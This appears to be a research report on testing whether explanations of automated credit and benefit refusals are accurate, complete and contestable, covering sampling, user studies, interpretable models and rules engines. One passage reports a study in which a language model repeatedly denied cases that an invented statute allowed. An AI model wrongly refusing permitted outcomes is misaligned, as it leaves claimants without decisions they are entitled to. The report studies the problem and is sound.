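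If replacing her credit history and balances lowers the risk from 40% to 22%, comprehensiveness is 18 percentage points, and higher is better. If the other person's file reaches 35% with her history and balances, sufficiency is 5 points, the difference from her 40%, and lower is better. The letter passes both tests because the bank would have approved her at 22% and refused the other person at 35%.

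The two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. In the two-fault example, if either fault is enough for a refusal, a letter that names only A gets a perfect score for sufficiency and zero for comprehensiveness. If the system refuses only people with both faults, the same letter gets the best possible score for comprehensiveness and the worst possible score for sufficiency. A bank should therefore decide what to claim in its letter, word the letter accordingly and test that claim.

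A stated reason looks false if removing it from the refused file doesn't lower the risk and adding it to an acceptable file doesn't raise it. The bank should still test it together with other facts before rejecting it. If a system refuses anyone with at least two of three faults, and an applicant has all three, each fault would seem irrelevant when tested alone, because removing it leaves two and adding it to a file with no faults makes only one.

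*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. It inserts one word into a prompt, such as "secretly" in a sentence about a man who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Besides omissions, the study counts cases where the model cites the word although it did not change the answer. When a model's answers vary between runs, the bank has to compare rates. If the model refuses in 90 of 100 runs with a fact and 60 of 100 without it, the fact clearly matters, though the model would often have refused anyway.

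Some popular measures are poor substitutes for this test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also scores explanations by their overlap with the evidence that people marked as relevant. A letter that gave debts as the reason would score well even if the decision had depended on the applicant's neighbourhood. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) describes fidelity as the share of cases in which an explanation correctly predicts the model's result. A method could average 95% fidelity and still be wrong about nearly everyone with a foreign credit history.

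### Whether a more important reason is missing

A reason can be true without being a principal reason. The bank can test for omissions by comparing the effect of the weakest reason in the letter with the effect of the strongest factor left out. Suppose the weakest reason listed is the woman's card balances, and changing them would lower her risk by 6 points. If changing her recent credit inquiries, which the letter omits, would lower it by 8, the letter fails the test. With 20 groups of related factors, testing each group and each pair takes 210 runs of the model, which requires little computation for an ensemble of decision trees.

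A language model that reads a file of letters and statements has no such list. The bank can delete each document in turn, then each paragraph of the documents that mattered, and ask another model to suggest facts that several documents imply together. However long the bank searches, it cannot prove that it has found everything.

The bank can still measure how often its search fails by planting known reasons in test files. It takes 100 files that the model approves and adds to each a fact that turns the approval into a refusal, such as a letter announcing redundancies at the applicant's workplace. Staff who don't know what was added then prepare the notices in the usual way. If 88 notices name the planted fact, the procedure misses about one decisive factor in eight. Some planted facts should be awkward for the bank, such as a neighbourhood, and some should be spread over several documents.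 Real causes may be harder to find than planted ones, so the true miss rate could be higher.

### Whether the person can check and contest the decision

American courts have held that reasons must be detailed enough to be informative, according to the American Bar Association's *Adverse action notice compliance considerations for creditors that use AI*. A stricter test is whether the applicant can check the reason against her own records. She would struggle to check "high card balances", but she could compare "card balances of $4,200, reported by the credit agency on 1 May" with her statements. Regulation B doesn't require this much detail, so a letter could fail this test and still be lawful.

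A bank can measure whether its letters help people find errors by putting wrong balances into test files and giving volunteers the resulting letters along with the correct statements. It then counts how many volunteers find the error. The letter fails if they do no better than people whose letter gave only the factor's name.

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, ran a large experiment of this kind for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five imaginary credit applications and paid them for correct answers. A simple decision tree had accepted one applicant correctly and refused one correctly. It had refused the other three wrongly:

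- The data wrongly included a debt collection account.
- The tree considered only debt collection accounts and ignored everything else, including an income of £180,000.
- The tree ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw the applicant's true profile and was randomly assigned one of four kinds of letter. The table shows the share of correct judgements and the share of participants who felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

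| What the letter contained | All five decisions | Wrong data | Reliance on one factor | Relevant facts ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the available data | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| The factors used and their importance | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| The factors used, with averages and data sources | 78% | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, with the exact decision rule | 75% | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

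Letters that explained the decision made people more confident and slightly better at finding wrong data, but much worse at noticing a bad rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the rule check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. Their suggestion fits the results, though the experiment did not test it directly.

The setting was easier than real life because participants had an accurate profile and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, whereas a real applicant has to find her own records. The refusals of high earners were "wrong" only according to the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment. Since every participant received some explanation, the experiment cannot show whether an explanation is better than none.

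The experiment does show that a letter can be faithful and still make its reader worse at contesting the decision. Lenders should still disclose the rule, because applicants need it to know what to change. The letters with reasons listed only the data that the tree had used, so nobody tested reasons together with a list of everything the lender had on file. That combination would be cheap to test and might let people notice that the tree had ignored an income.

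Other evidence is mixed. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews earlier user studies, some of which found that counterfactuals affected people's responses more than other explanations did. In one of the reviewed studies, neither counterfactuals nor examples improved people's understanding compared with no explanation, and people followed an app's advice even when it was wrong.

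Regulators have tested notices on readers before. The CFPB's *Disclosure Testing Report* describes two rounds of consumer interviews about sample loan payment notices, which were revised between rounds. In Britain, the FCA's Consumer Duty already requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications help customers make informed decisions.

Even a reader who understands the letter perfectly may lack grounds to overturn the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* distinguishes four levels of contestability. The strongest grounds are that the decision was wrong about the person, or that the facts on file did not justify it. It concludes that explanations combined with human intuition support challenges only at the two weaker levels, which concern inaccuracies in the model. Evidence that several equally accurate models disagree about an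 applicant, for example, can support a stronger challenge. A bank that wants its refusals to be contestable could therefore run a second model of similar accuracy and disclose whether it would have approved the applicant.

For applicants who want a different result next time, the bank can use Arunkumar's test to check whether changing exactly the facts the bank named would reverse the refusal. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that standard methods for explaining credit decisions can name facts that people cannot change, or facts that would not alter the result if changed. This supports the critics cited in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), who argue that adverse action notices rarely give applicants anything they can act on.

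A suggested change also has to be realistic for the person. In the user study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), one participant ruled out raising a credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not increase their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. A lender could ask applicants for such limits before it searches for changes, then count how many applicants get at least one suggestion that respects their limits and would change the decision.

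### How many notices to check

A bank cannot run every test on every notice, but it can test a random sample. If a share $p$ of all notices contain a false reason, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen notices contain none is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 5% and $n$ at 59, this chance is just under 5%. A bank that checks 59 random notices and finds no false reason can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of its notices are accurate.

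The bank needs a larger sample to demonstrate higher accuracy. The table shows the sample size needed for each level of accuracy, and how many people could still be misinformed if the bank refuses 100,000 applicants a year.

| Accuracy to demonstrate | Sample if no notice is false | Sample if one notice is false | People who could still get a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 5,000 a year |
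| 99% | 299 | 473 | 1,000 a year |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 100 a year |

Before it starts testing, the bank has to choose the sample size and the number of failures it will accept. If it keeps drawing new samples of 59 until one has no failures, that result is not evidence of a low failure rate.

At a 2% error rate, the bank would misinform 2,000 people a year. It would still have a 30% chance of finding no false reason in a sample of 59, but only about a 0.2% chance in a sample of 299. A sample of 59 is therefore too small for a large lender.

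These figures assume that the checker recognises every false reason. If she catches 80% of them, the bank needs 74 clean notices instead of 59 to demonstrate 95% accuracy. Errors also cluster. If a faulty reason code gives false reasons to the 1% of applicants who have foreign credit histories, a random sample of 59 would include none of these applicants 55% of the time. The bank should also sample long files, borderline cases and unusual applicants separately.

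None of the laws covered here sets a permitted error rate. Regulation B entitles each applicant to accurate reasons, so a bank whose notices are accurate 99% of the time still breaks the rule in the other 1% of cases. A permitted rate would instead set when a procedure is good enough to use. The CFPB could set one for credit, and Colorado's attorney general could do so in the rules the state is still drafting. In the EU, data protection authorities could issue guidance and standards bodies could agree on technical limits.

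They would have to weigh the harm a false reason does, the chance the person discovers it, and the cost of more checking. They could also compare the system with alternatives. A 2% error rate would be hard to defend if a points table predicted defaults nearly as well and always gave accurate reasons. The permitted rate should also be lower when the stakes are higher.

Sampling could also help a bank in court. To rely on Regulation B's exception for inadvertent errors, a lender must show that it had procedures to avoid them, and regular checks would be good evidence of that. But records of those checks would count against a bank that found a recurring error and did nothing.

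### Tests for systems that make many decisions

**The same case should get the same reasons.** The bank can run 100 files ten times each and count how often the stated reasons change while the decision stays the same. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods for stability from 1 to 5. SHAP got 4, while LIME and DiCE, a method that searches for counterfactuals, got 1 because they rely on random steps. A lender can hide this problem by using the same random numbers every time. The letters would then be consistent, but the reasons would still depend on an arbitrary setting, so the test should use different random numbers for each run.

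**Explanations should be equally good for different groups.** Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues call this homogeneity and cite a 2022 study that found explanations can be more faithful for some groups than others. The bank can compare the rates of false reasons, missing reasons and failed advice for each group. Checking 59 notices per group would show only that each group's error rate is probably below 5%. To reliably detect a difference between rates of 2% and 4%, the bank needs about 1,100 notices from each group. That may be impossible for small minorities, so the bank could use matched test files for them instead.

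**Reasons should stay accurate after an update.** Consumer Finance Monitor's *Regulatory requirements related to adverse action notifications* (2025) reports that United States examiners have suggested that lenders test updates to automated disclosure systems. A bank can keep a fixed set of old files, run them through the new model and check that the resulting notices match how that model made its decisions. The reasons may change, but the notices fail if they still describe the old model. A bank that checked 299 notices after each monthly update would check 3,588 a year.

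**An outsider should be able to verify the reasons.** *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. An auditor should therefore choose which letters to check, and the bank should register its method and comparison group in advance. The measure is the share of letters the auditor can reproduce from the archived model, the file and the registered method. The examiners also suggested a second review of every adverse action notice, but a reviewer with only the file and the letter can judge whether the reasons are plausible, not whether they are faithful.

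**The explanation has to arrive on time.** Wipfli's *Adverse action notice requirements and how lenders can avoid risk* explains that a United States lender usually has 30 days to notify the applicant, starting when it has enough information to decide, for example when it receives proof of the applicant's income. The bank should count the letters that miss the deadline, including those that need extra checks, because an average would hide the slowest cases. At 100,000 refusals a year, 210 test runs per refusal would total 21 million runs, which computers can handle. If an expert had to spend two hours on each refusal instead, the bank would need more than 100 full-time experts.

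### Proposals that translate the law into technical properties

*How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 properties of explanations with the requirements of three areas of European law: the duties of people who manage others' affairs, the GDPR, and product safety and liability. It concludes that each area requires different properties and that current methods don't fully meet the requirements of any area. The biggest gaps are in correctness and estimates of confidence. For example, a bank can say that high card balances were the main reason for a decision, but existing methods rarely estimate how likely that statement is to be wrong. Fresz and colleagues see a role for standards bodies in settling norms for such properties.

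Sovrano and colleagues did the same for the AI Act. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must include all the factors that influenced the decision and no others. It must also be stable and short, but it need not describe the model's full reasoning. They combined their ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each explanation method, and SHAP scored highest for Article 86, at 0.8.

This ranking is a weak guide to compliance. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial ratings and then revised them using the literature, without running the methods on actual decisions. SHAP received the highest possible score for not overlooking relevant factors, yet Shanklin and colleagues showed that a letter listing the factors with the largest Shapley values can omit those whose correction would help most. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores don't prove compliance, and they leave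 others to set the minimum for each property.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal experts technical explanations of a credit decision and asked whether the explanations complied with the GDPR. It found no method that clearly did. The experts' opinions depended heavily on whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights, which supports testing explanation letters on readers as well as checking them against the model.

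### What interpretability research would have to deliver

For frontier models, the most urgent need is a known error rate for the explanation method. Researchers who edit a concept such as "young child" inside a model should be able to state how often the edit misses a real influence and how often it finds one that isn't there. They could measure both on files with planted facts. The files should be as long and untidy as real applications, because a method that works on short prompts may fail on bank statements.

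To establish that the letter names the principal reasons, researchers would also need to show that no single factor missing from the attribution graphs could outweigh the weakest reason in the letter.

The methods would also have to work when the developer runs them, since most deployers cannot inspect the models they rent. An auditor should be able to submit a file with a planted fact and check whether the developer's report identifies it. This would test the developer's procedure without giving the auditor the model's parameters.

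| Legal requirement | Test | Points table | Tree ensemble | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Actually applied", "accurately describe" | No false reason in 299 random notices | Read the points | Shapley values, confirmed by rerunning the model with changed facts | Repeated runs with facts changed; edits to activations for inferred facts, once their error rates are known |
| "Principal" | No omitted factor outweighs a stated one | Compare all the points | Test every group of factors and every pair | No method yet; needs a search with a low miss rate on planted facts, or a limit on the unexplained part |
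| "Specific" | Readers find planted errors in the data | State the fact, its value and its source | The same, with narrow reason codes | Quote the passage and state the inference; needs descriptions of activations without invented details |
| Ability to contest or reverse the decision | Readers notice bad rules; the named changes lead to approval | Calculate the missing points | Counterfactual search, then a rerun | Proposed changes, checked by repeated runs; needs a way to find every independent reason |
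| Consistent reasons | Repeated runs give the same reasons | Automatic | Exact Shapley values with a fixed comparison group | Fixed version and settings; needs a measure of how far the reasons vary |
| Equal quality across groups | Similar error rates in each group | Check that the wording is equally clear | Compare samples from each group | The same, plus matched files; needs probes that work equally well for each group |
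| Accuracy after updates, and outside verification | An auditor reproduces the reasons for each version | Keep the old tables | Archive the model, the data and the method | Archived versions or reruns by the developer; needs tests with facts planted by the auditor |
| Deadline | All letters arrive on time, including difficult cases | Immediate | Automated runs | Automated runs and probes; attribution graphs need to work without hours of expert reading |

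## What to do when no adequate explanation is available

A bank or benefits agency may test a frontier language model thoroughly and still not know why it rejects applicants. The institution can then keep the model out of the decision, switch to a model whose workings people can inspect directly, use the language model only to extract facts and then apply explicit rules to them, or have a person decide the case from scratch.

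### Keeping the model out of the decision

If a deployer stops using the model for a decision, it doesn't have to explain the model and can meet its duties as well as it did before adopting it. It loses whatever speed or accuracy the model added. That could be expensive for a company like the Austrian energy supplier, which had too many applications to check by hand. But a points table is also fast, so few organisations have to choose between a frontier model and reading every file.

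A United States lender can keep some of the benefit of a model it cannot explain, because it owes reasons mainly when it refuses credit or worsens the terms. It could let the model approve strong applications and send the rest to a points table or a loan officer. Applicants the model did not approve would still wait longer and face a second test. An officer who knew that the model had approved none of her files might also judge them more harshly. To reduce that risk, the lender could mix in some files the model had approved. It should also compare approval rates between groups.

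### Using a model that people can read

The bank could instead decide with a points table or a short list of rules. The reasons it gives would then come directly from that table or those rules, which would make it much easier to satisfy both Regulation B and the EU requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". The main drawback is lost accuracy, and researchers disagree about how large the loss is.

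In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate. When the data are meaningful facts in a table, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. COMPAS, the risk tool in *Loomis*, uses more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending just as accurately.

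Rudin adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset understate the value of readable models, because people who can see what a model does can also find faults in its data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements.

Recent comparisons mostly find some loss of accuracy. They usually measure accuracy by AUC, which in lending is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table shows results from *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) and *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen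 and colleagues, 2024). Logistic regression adds up weighted facts, much as a points table does.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Complex model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default in Taiwan | 0.719 | 0.775 (tree ensemble) | Kanziga and colleagues |
| Having a bank account in East Africa | 0.854 | 0.873 (tree ensemble) | Kanziga and colleagues |
| Completing a degree in Denmark | 0.685 | 0.696 (transformer, the design behind language models) | Nielsen and colleagues |

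In Denmark, ranking students by school grades and study programme scored at most 0.646, so most of the gain came from using any model. The gap in Taiwan is large enough to matter, since the tree ensemble would correctly order about 56 more of every 1,000 pairs. A readable model that can fit curves might close part of that gap. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tested such a model on other data and found a gap of 0.017.

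The best evidence against Rudin comes from *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021), which used American credit records with over 500 facts about each borrower. A lender free to use any tree ensemble would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a simple regression on a few variables narrowed the difference by only 1 point and made its predictions considerably worse. A regulator who instead checked the complex model for the variables most closely linked to the difference could nearly eliminate it, and the model would still predict well.

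A regulator's audit can reduce disparities more than a very simple model does. But the audit describes the audited model's average behaviour, so an applicant still would not learn why the lender turned her down.

Some lenders may prefer a compromise that adds a tree ensemble's corrections to a logistic regression. Kanziga and colleagues found that these opaque corrections mattered most for people with little education, who were 32 percentage points more likely than others to fall in the least readable category. This would be worrying if it held for loans, since these people may find a refusal hardest to contest. But the measure tends to put anyone with a low predicted probability in that category, so much of the difference may come from how the measure is calculated.

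A readable model also has to be short enough for customers to follow. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) start with a formula that predicts loan default from 42 facts, which is fully visible but which few customers could follow. They reduced it to a rule with seven facts, and across four financial datasets they found that dropping the weaker facts barely reduced accuracy. The simplest rules could still rank people differently from the full formula. A bank that puts a short rule in its letters must therefore also use that rule to make its decisions, or the letters will explain refusals with a rule that did not produce them.

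Rudin's argument is mainly about data in tables, and there is much less evidence for letters and statements. *ClinStructor* (2025) reports that few interpretable methods exist for text, and that researchers tested one notable method only on simple tasks with about 250 examples.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a more ambitious alternative in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to route much of each prediction through named concepts from a library of more than 33,000. It scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. A bank using this model could calculate how much each concept contributed to an answer, but it still would not know why the model had detected a concept such as "unreliable borrower" in someone's file.

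### Letting the model read while rules decide

A language model can read documents without making the decision. Suppose an agency pays a monthly food benefit, and claimants send in payslips, leases and bank statements in no fixed format. The model only fills in five fields from these documents. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) uses the same five categories to study California's food benefit, but the values and rules below are invented.

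| Field | Value | Source | Rule | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $2,450 | Payslip, 31 October | 1: regular income of at most $2,200 for a household of two | No |
| Lives in the state | Yes | Lease | 2: must live in the state | Yes |
| Citizenship | Citizen | Passport | 3: must be a citizen or have an eligible status | Yes |
| Savings | $640 | Bank statement, October | 4: at most $3,000 | Yes |
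| Student | No | No college documents found | 5: students must meet extra conditions | Yes |

An ordinary program then applies the rules, refuses the claim and fills in a notice:

> We refused your claim because your income is above the limit. We recorded $2,450 a month, from your payslip of 31 October. Rule 1 sets a limit of $2,200 for a household of two. You met the other four conditions. We have attached everything we recorded and a list of the documents we read. If anything is wrong or missing, you can tell us and we will apply the rules again.

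Suppose the October payslip included $400 in back pay, which is not regular income. The claimant can spot the mistake because she knows she normally earns $2,050. Once an employee has checked the payslip, the agency changes one field, reruns the rules and pays her. She does not need to know why the model misread the payslip, which nobody could have told her.

The notice gives the true reason for the refusal, and a court could review the rule like any other. The notice also comes close to what French authorities must disclose on request about decisions involving an algorithm. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) lists the required items as how far the algorithm contributed, the data and their source, the parameters applied to the person, and the operations the algorithm carried out. The agency would only have to add that a language model read the documents.

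Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla propose a further check on the notice. They used a language model to translate California's eligibility rules into formal logic and collected 50 disputed decisions from the state's public record of appeals. A program then tested whether each explanation was consistent with the rules and the facts and, if it was not, identified the conflicting clause. A conflict shows that the notice fails to justify the decision, though the decision may still be right.

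An agency that also lets the language model apply the rules risks wrongful decisions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this on rules with exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases wrong under an invented statute on spacecraft certification, each time denying something the rules allowed. Ten more attempts at each of these cases produced no correct answers. A prompt that targeted the problem cut wrongful refusals from 7 to 4 but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

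By April a model under the same name got only 1.5% of the cases wrong, and newer models may do better. But a model's accuracy can fall without notice, whereas explicit rules give the same answer until someone changes them. Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in this conclusion, because their company, Aethis, is piloting a rules engine for British immigration cases. People have to check the engine's rules carefully, because a language model drafts them and one wrong rule could affect every claimant.

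The agency loses any information that does not fit its fields. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) measured this loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, wrote ten yes-or-no questions and answered them for each text, and a logistic regression made the decision from the answers. This method sorted 81.3% of news articles correctly, compared with 89.7% when the model sorted them directly.

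On credit records the method did better than the model alone, with 69.0% against 50.7%, because the model alone rated roughly four in five people as risky. The tests were small, and a frontier model might judge credit records much better, but the results show that separating extraction from decision does not always reduce accuracy.

### Errors in the extracted facts

The extraction itself is still opaque. If the model gets each of the five fields wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, about 5% of claims will contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^5$). Rudin makes a similar calculation for typing errors in COMPAS, which has 130 or more inputs, and finds that over half of all forms would contain a mistake. An agency should therefore use as few fields as the rules allow.

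The agency can require the model to quote a passage for every value and have a program confirm that the passage exists in the source document. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) reports that a check against the source documents eliminated invented text when a language model extracted facts from criminal-court opinions. Such a check would not have caught the back-pay error, because the payslip did show $2,450.

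Staff can check the doubtful cases. At Germany's central bank, the system in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) flags ambiguous documents for human review, because wrongly accepting a security is worse than making an unnecessary check. A benefits agency should instead guard against wrongful refusals and never let a doubtful field cause a refusal by itself.

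Claimants will find it harder to notice a missing fact than a wrong one. If the model misses a letter about childcare costs, nothing in the notice looks false. The notice should therefore list the documents and all five fields, not only the field that led to the refusal.

This approach fails when a field requires judgement. A claimant can check the figure for her October pay, but "able to work despite back pain" is a conclusion. If a model draws that conclusion from medical letters, and the rule denies benefit to anyone who can work, the model has made the decision and the rule adds nothing. An official should fill in such a field and give her own reasons.

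### Having a person decide afresh

An official who reads the file without seeing the model's answer decides the case afresh. Her reasons are the real grounds for the decision, at least as much as in any human decision. This takes the most staff time, so deployers often have officials review the model's answer instead. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that most research shows people cannot review a model's answers reliably, and that requiring them to do so creates a false sense of security.

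*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a test of human review by the European Commission's research centre. In the test, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the people they chose had done well in an earlier task. Some professionals received advice from a system that used sex and nationality and strongly favoured men, and others from a system that ignored both.

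The researchers told participants whether their system was fair or discriminatory and showed them how each characteristic affected its advice. Participants were still equally likely to follow either system. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, so they were not deferring blindly. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

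Studies differ widely on how judges use risk tools. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which they often overrode such tools. Some judges did better than the tool. But in one study of sentencing, race helped predict when judges departed from the tool's advice.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people deferred too much to a system and four that did not. This deference was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, so experiments with online volunteers probably exaggerate it. Human reviewers may still fail when they are most needed; *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study in which people were less likely to step in when a recommendation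 was among the least accurate.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. An agency could therefore show its officials the facts a model extracts, with their sources, but not a recommendation.

### Audits and appeals instead of explanations

Some critics think individual explanations are the wrong remedy. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation looks like a remedy but changes nothing. They compared it with consent to privacy policies, which protects companies more than the people who agree without reading them.

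In their 2018 article, Edwards and Veale argue that a right to an explanation puts the burden on the person least able to carry it. The people who effectively use the existing right to request one's data are mainly journalists and insiders. Discrimination may also be visible only across all of a system's users, so an explanation given to one person would not reveal it. Explanations also often arrive after the harm is done.

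They would rely more on impact assessments before a system goes into use, on certification, and on organisations that can complain on behalf of many people. They also suggest secure archives where experts could examine models and data. They acknowledge that these measures have weaknesses. Certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify, and TRUSTe, a well-known American privacy seal, had long overlooked its members' breaches. Data protection authorities lack money and technical staff.

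Reasons alone often achieve little, as the critics say. *Beyond Explanation* examined 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Among those that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for people without access. This doesn't prove that access causes success, since people with strong cases may find it easier to get evidence. The figures also rely on a single researcher's classification of all the cases.

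A woman whose claim an agency refuses today needs an answer about her own case. Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 people a year and an audit of a sample finds that 98% of refusals are correct. The agency then wrongly refuses about 200 people a year, and she cannot learn from the audit whether she is one of them. The auditor might discover that the model often misreads payslips from one employer, but only she knows that $400 of her October pay was back pay. She can point this out only if the agency tells her that it counted the $400.

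Huang and Grote trace this argument to Vredenburgh, who bases the right to an explanation on people's need to speak up for themselves in an informed way. They also cite later critics who would thoroughly revise the right or reject it.

Easy appeals come closest to replacing an explanation. If an official decides the claim from scratch whenever someone asks, the claimant can win without knowing what went wrong. But many people will not ask, because they have no reason to suspect a mistake, and those who do will not know which documents to send. The agency should offer the appeal in the same letter as the reasons.

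### What the law accepts in place of reasons

Current law accepts few substitutes for an explanation. Having a person make the decision afresh can remove a duty to explain an automated decision, but most other measures only supplement an explanation.

| Measure | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| A person decides without seeing the system's output | Removes duties that depend on that output, including those in the GDPR, the AI Act and Colorado's statute. Lenders still owe that person's principal reasons, and public authorities owe her reasons wherever they would for any human decision |
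| Human review or appeal after a refusal | Only in addition under the GDPR. It does not replace a lender's notice or a public authority's reasons |
| Audits and impact assessments | Only in addition |
| Certification | Voluntary under the GDPR, and only in addition |
| A general public account of the system | Enough under Canada's federal directive at its lowest impact level, but not when a department refuses someone at a higher level |

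The GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, but Edwards and Veale point out that the assessment mainly helps builders and regulators and need not be public. Human oversight, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, also does not replace the explanation required by Article 86.

Colorado's statute comes closest to accepting review in place of reasons, but the attorney general's draft rules would require deployers to give reasons no matter how good their appeals process was.
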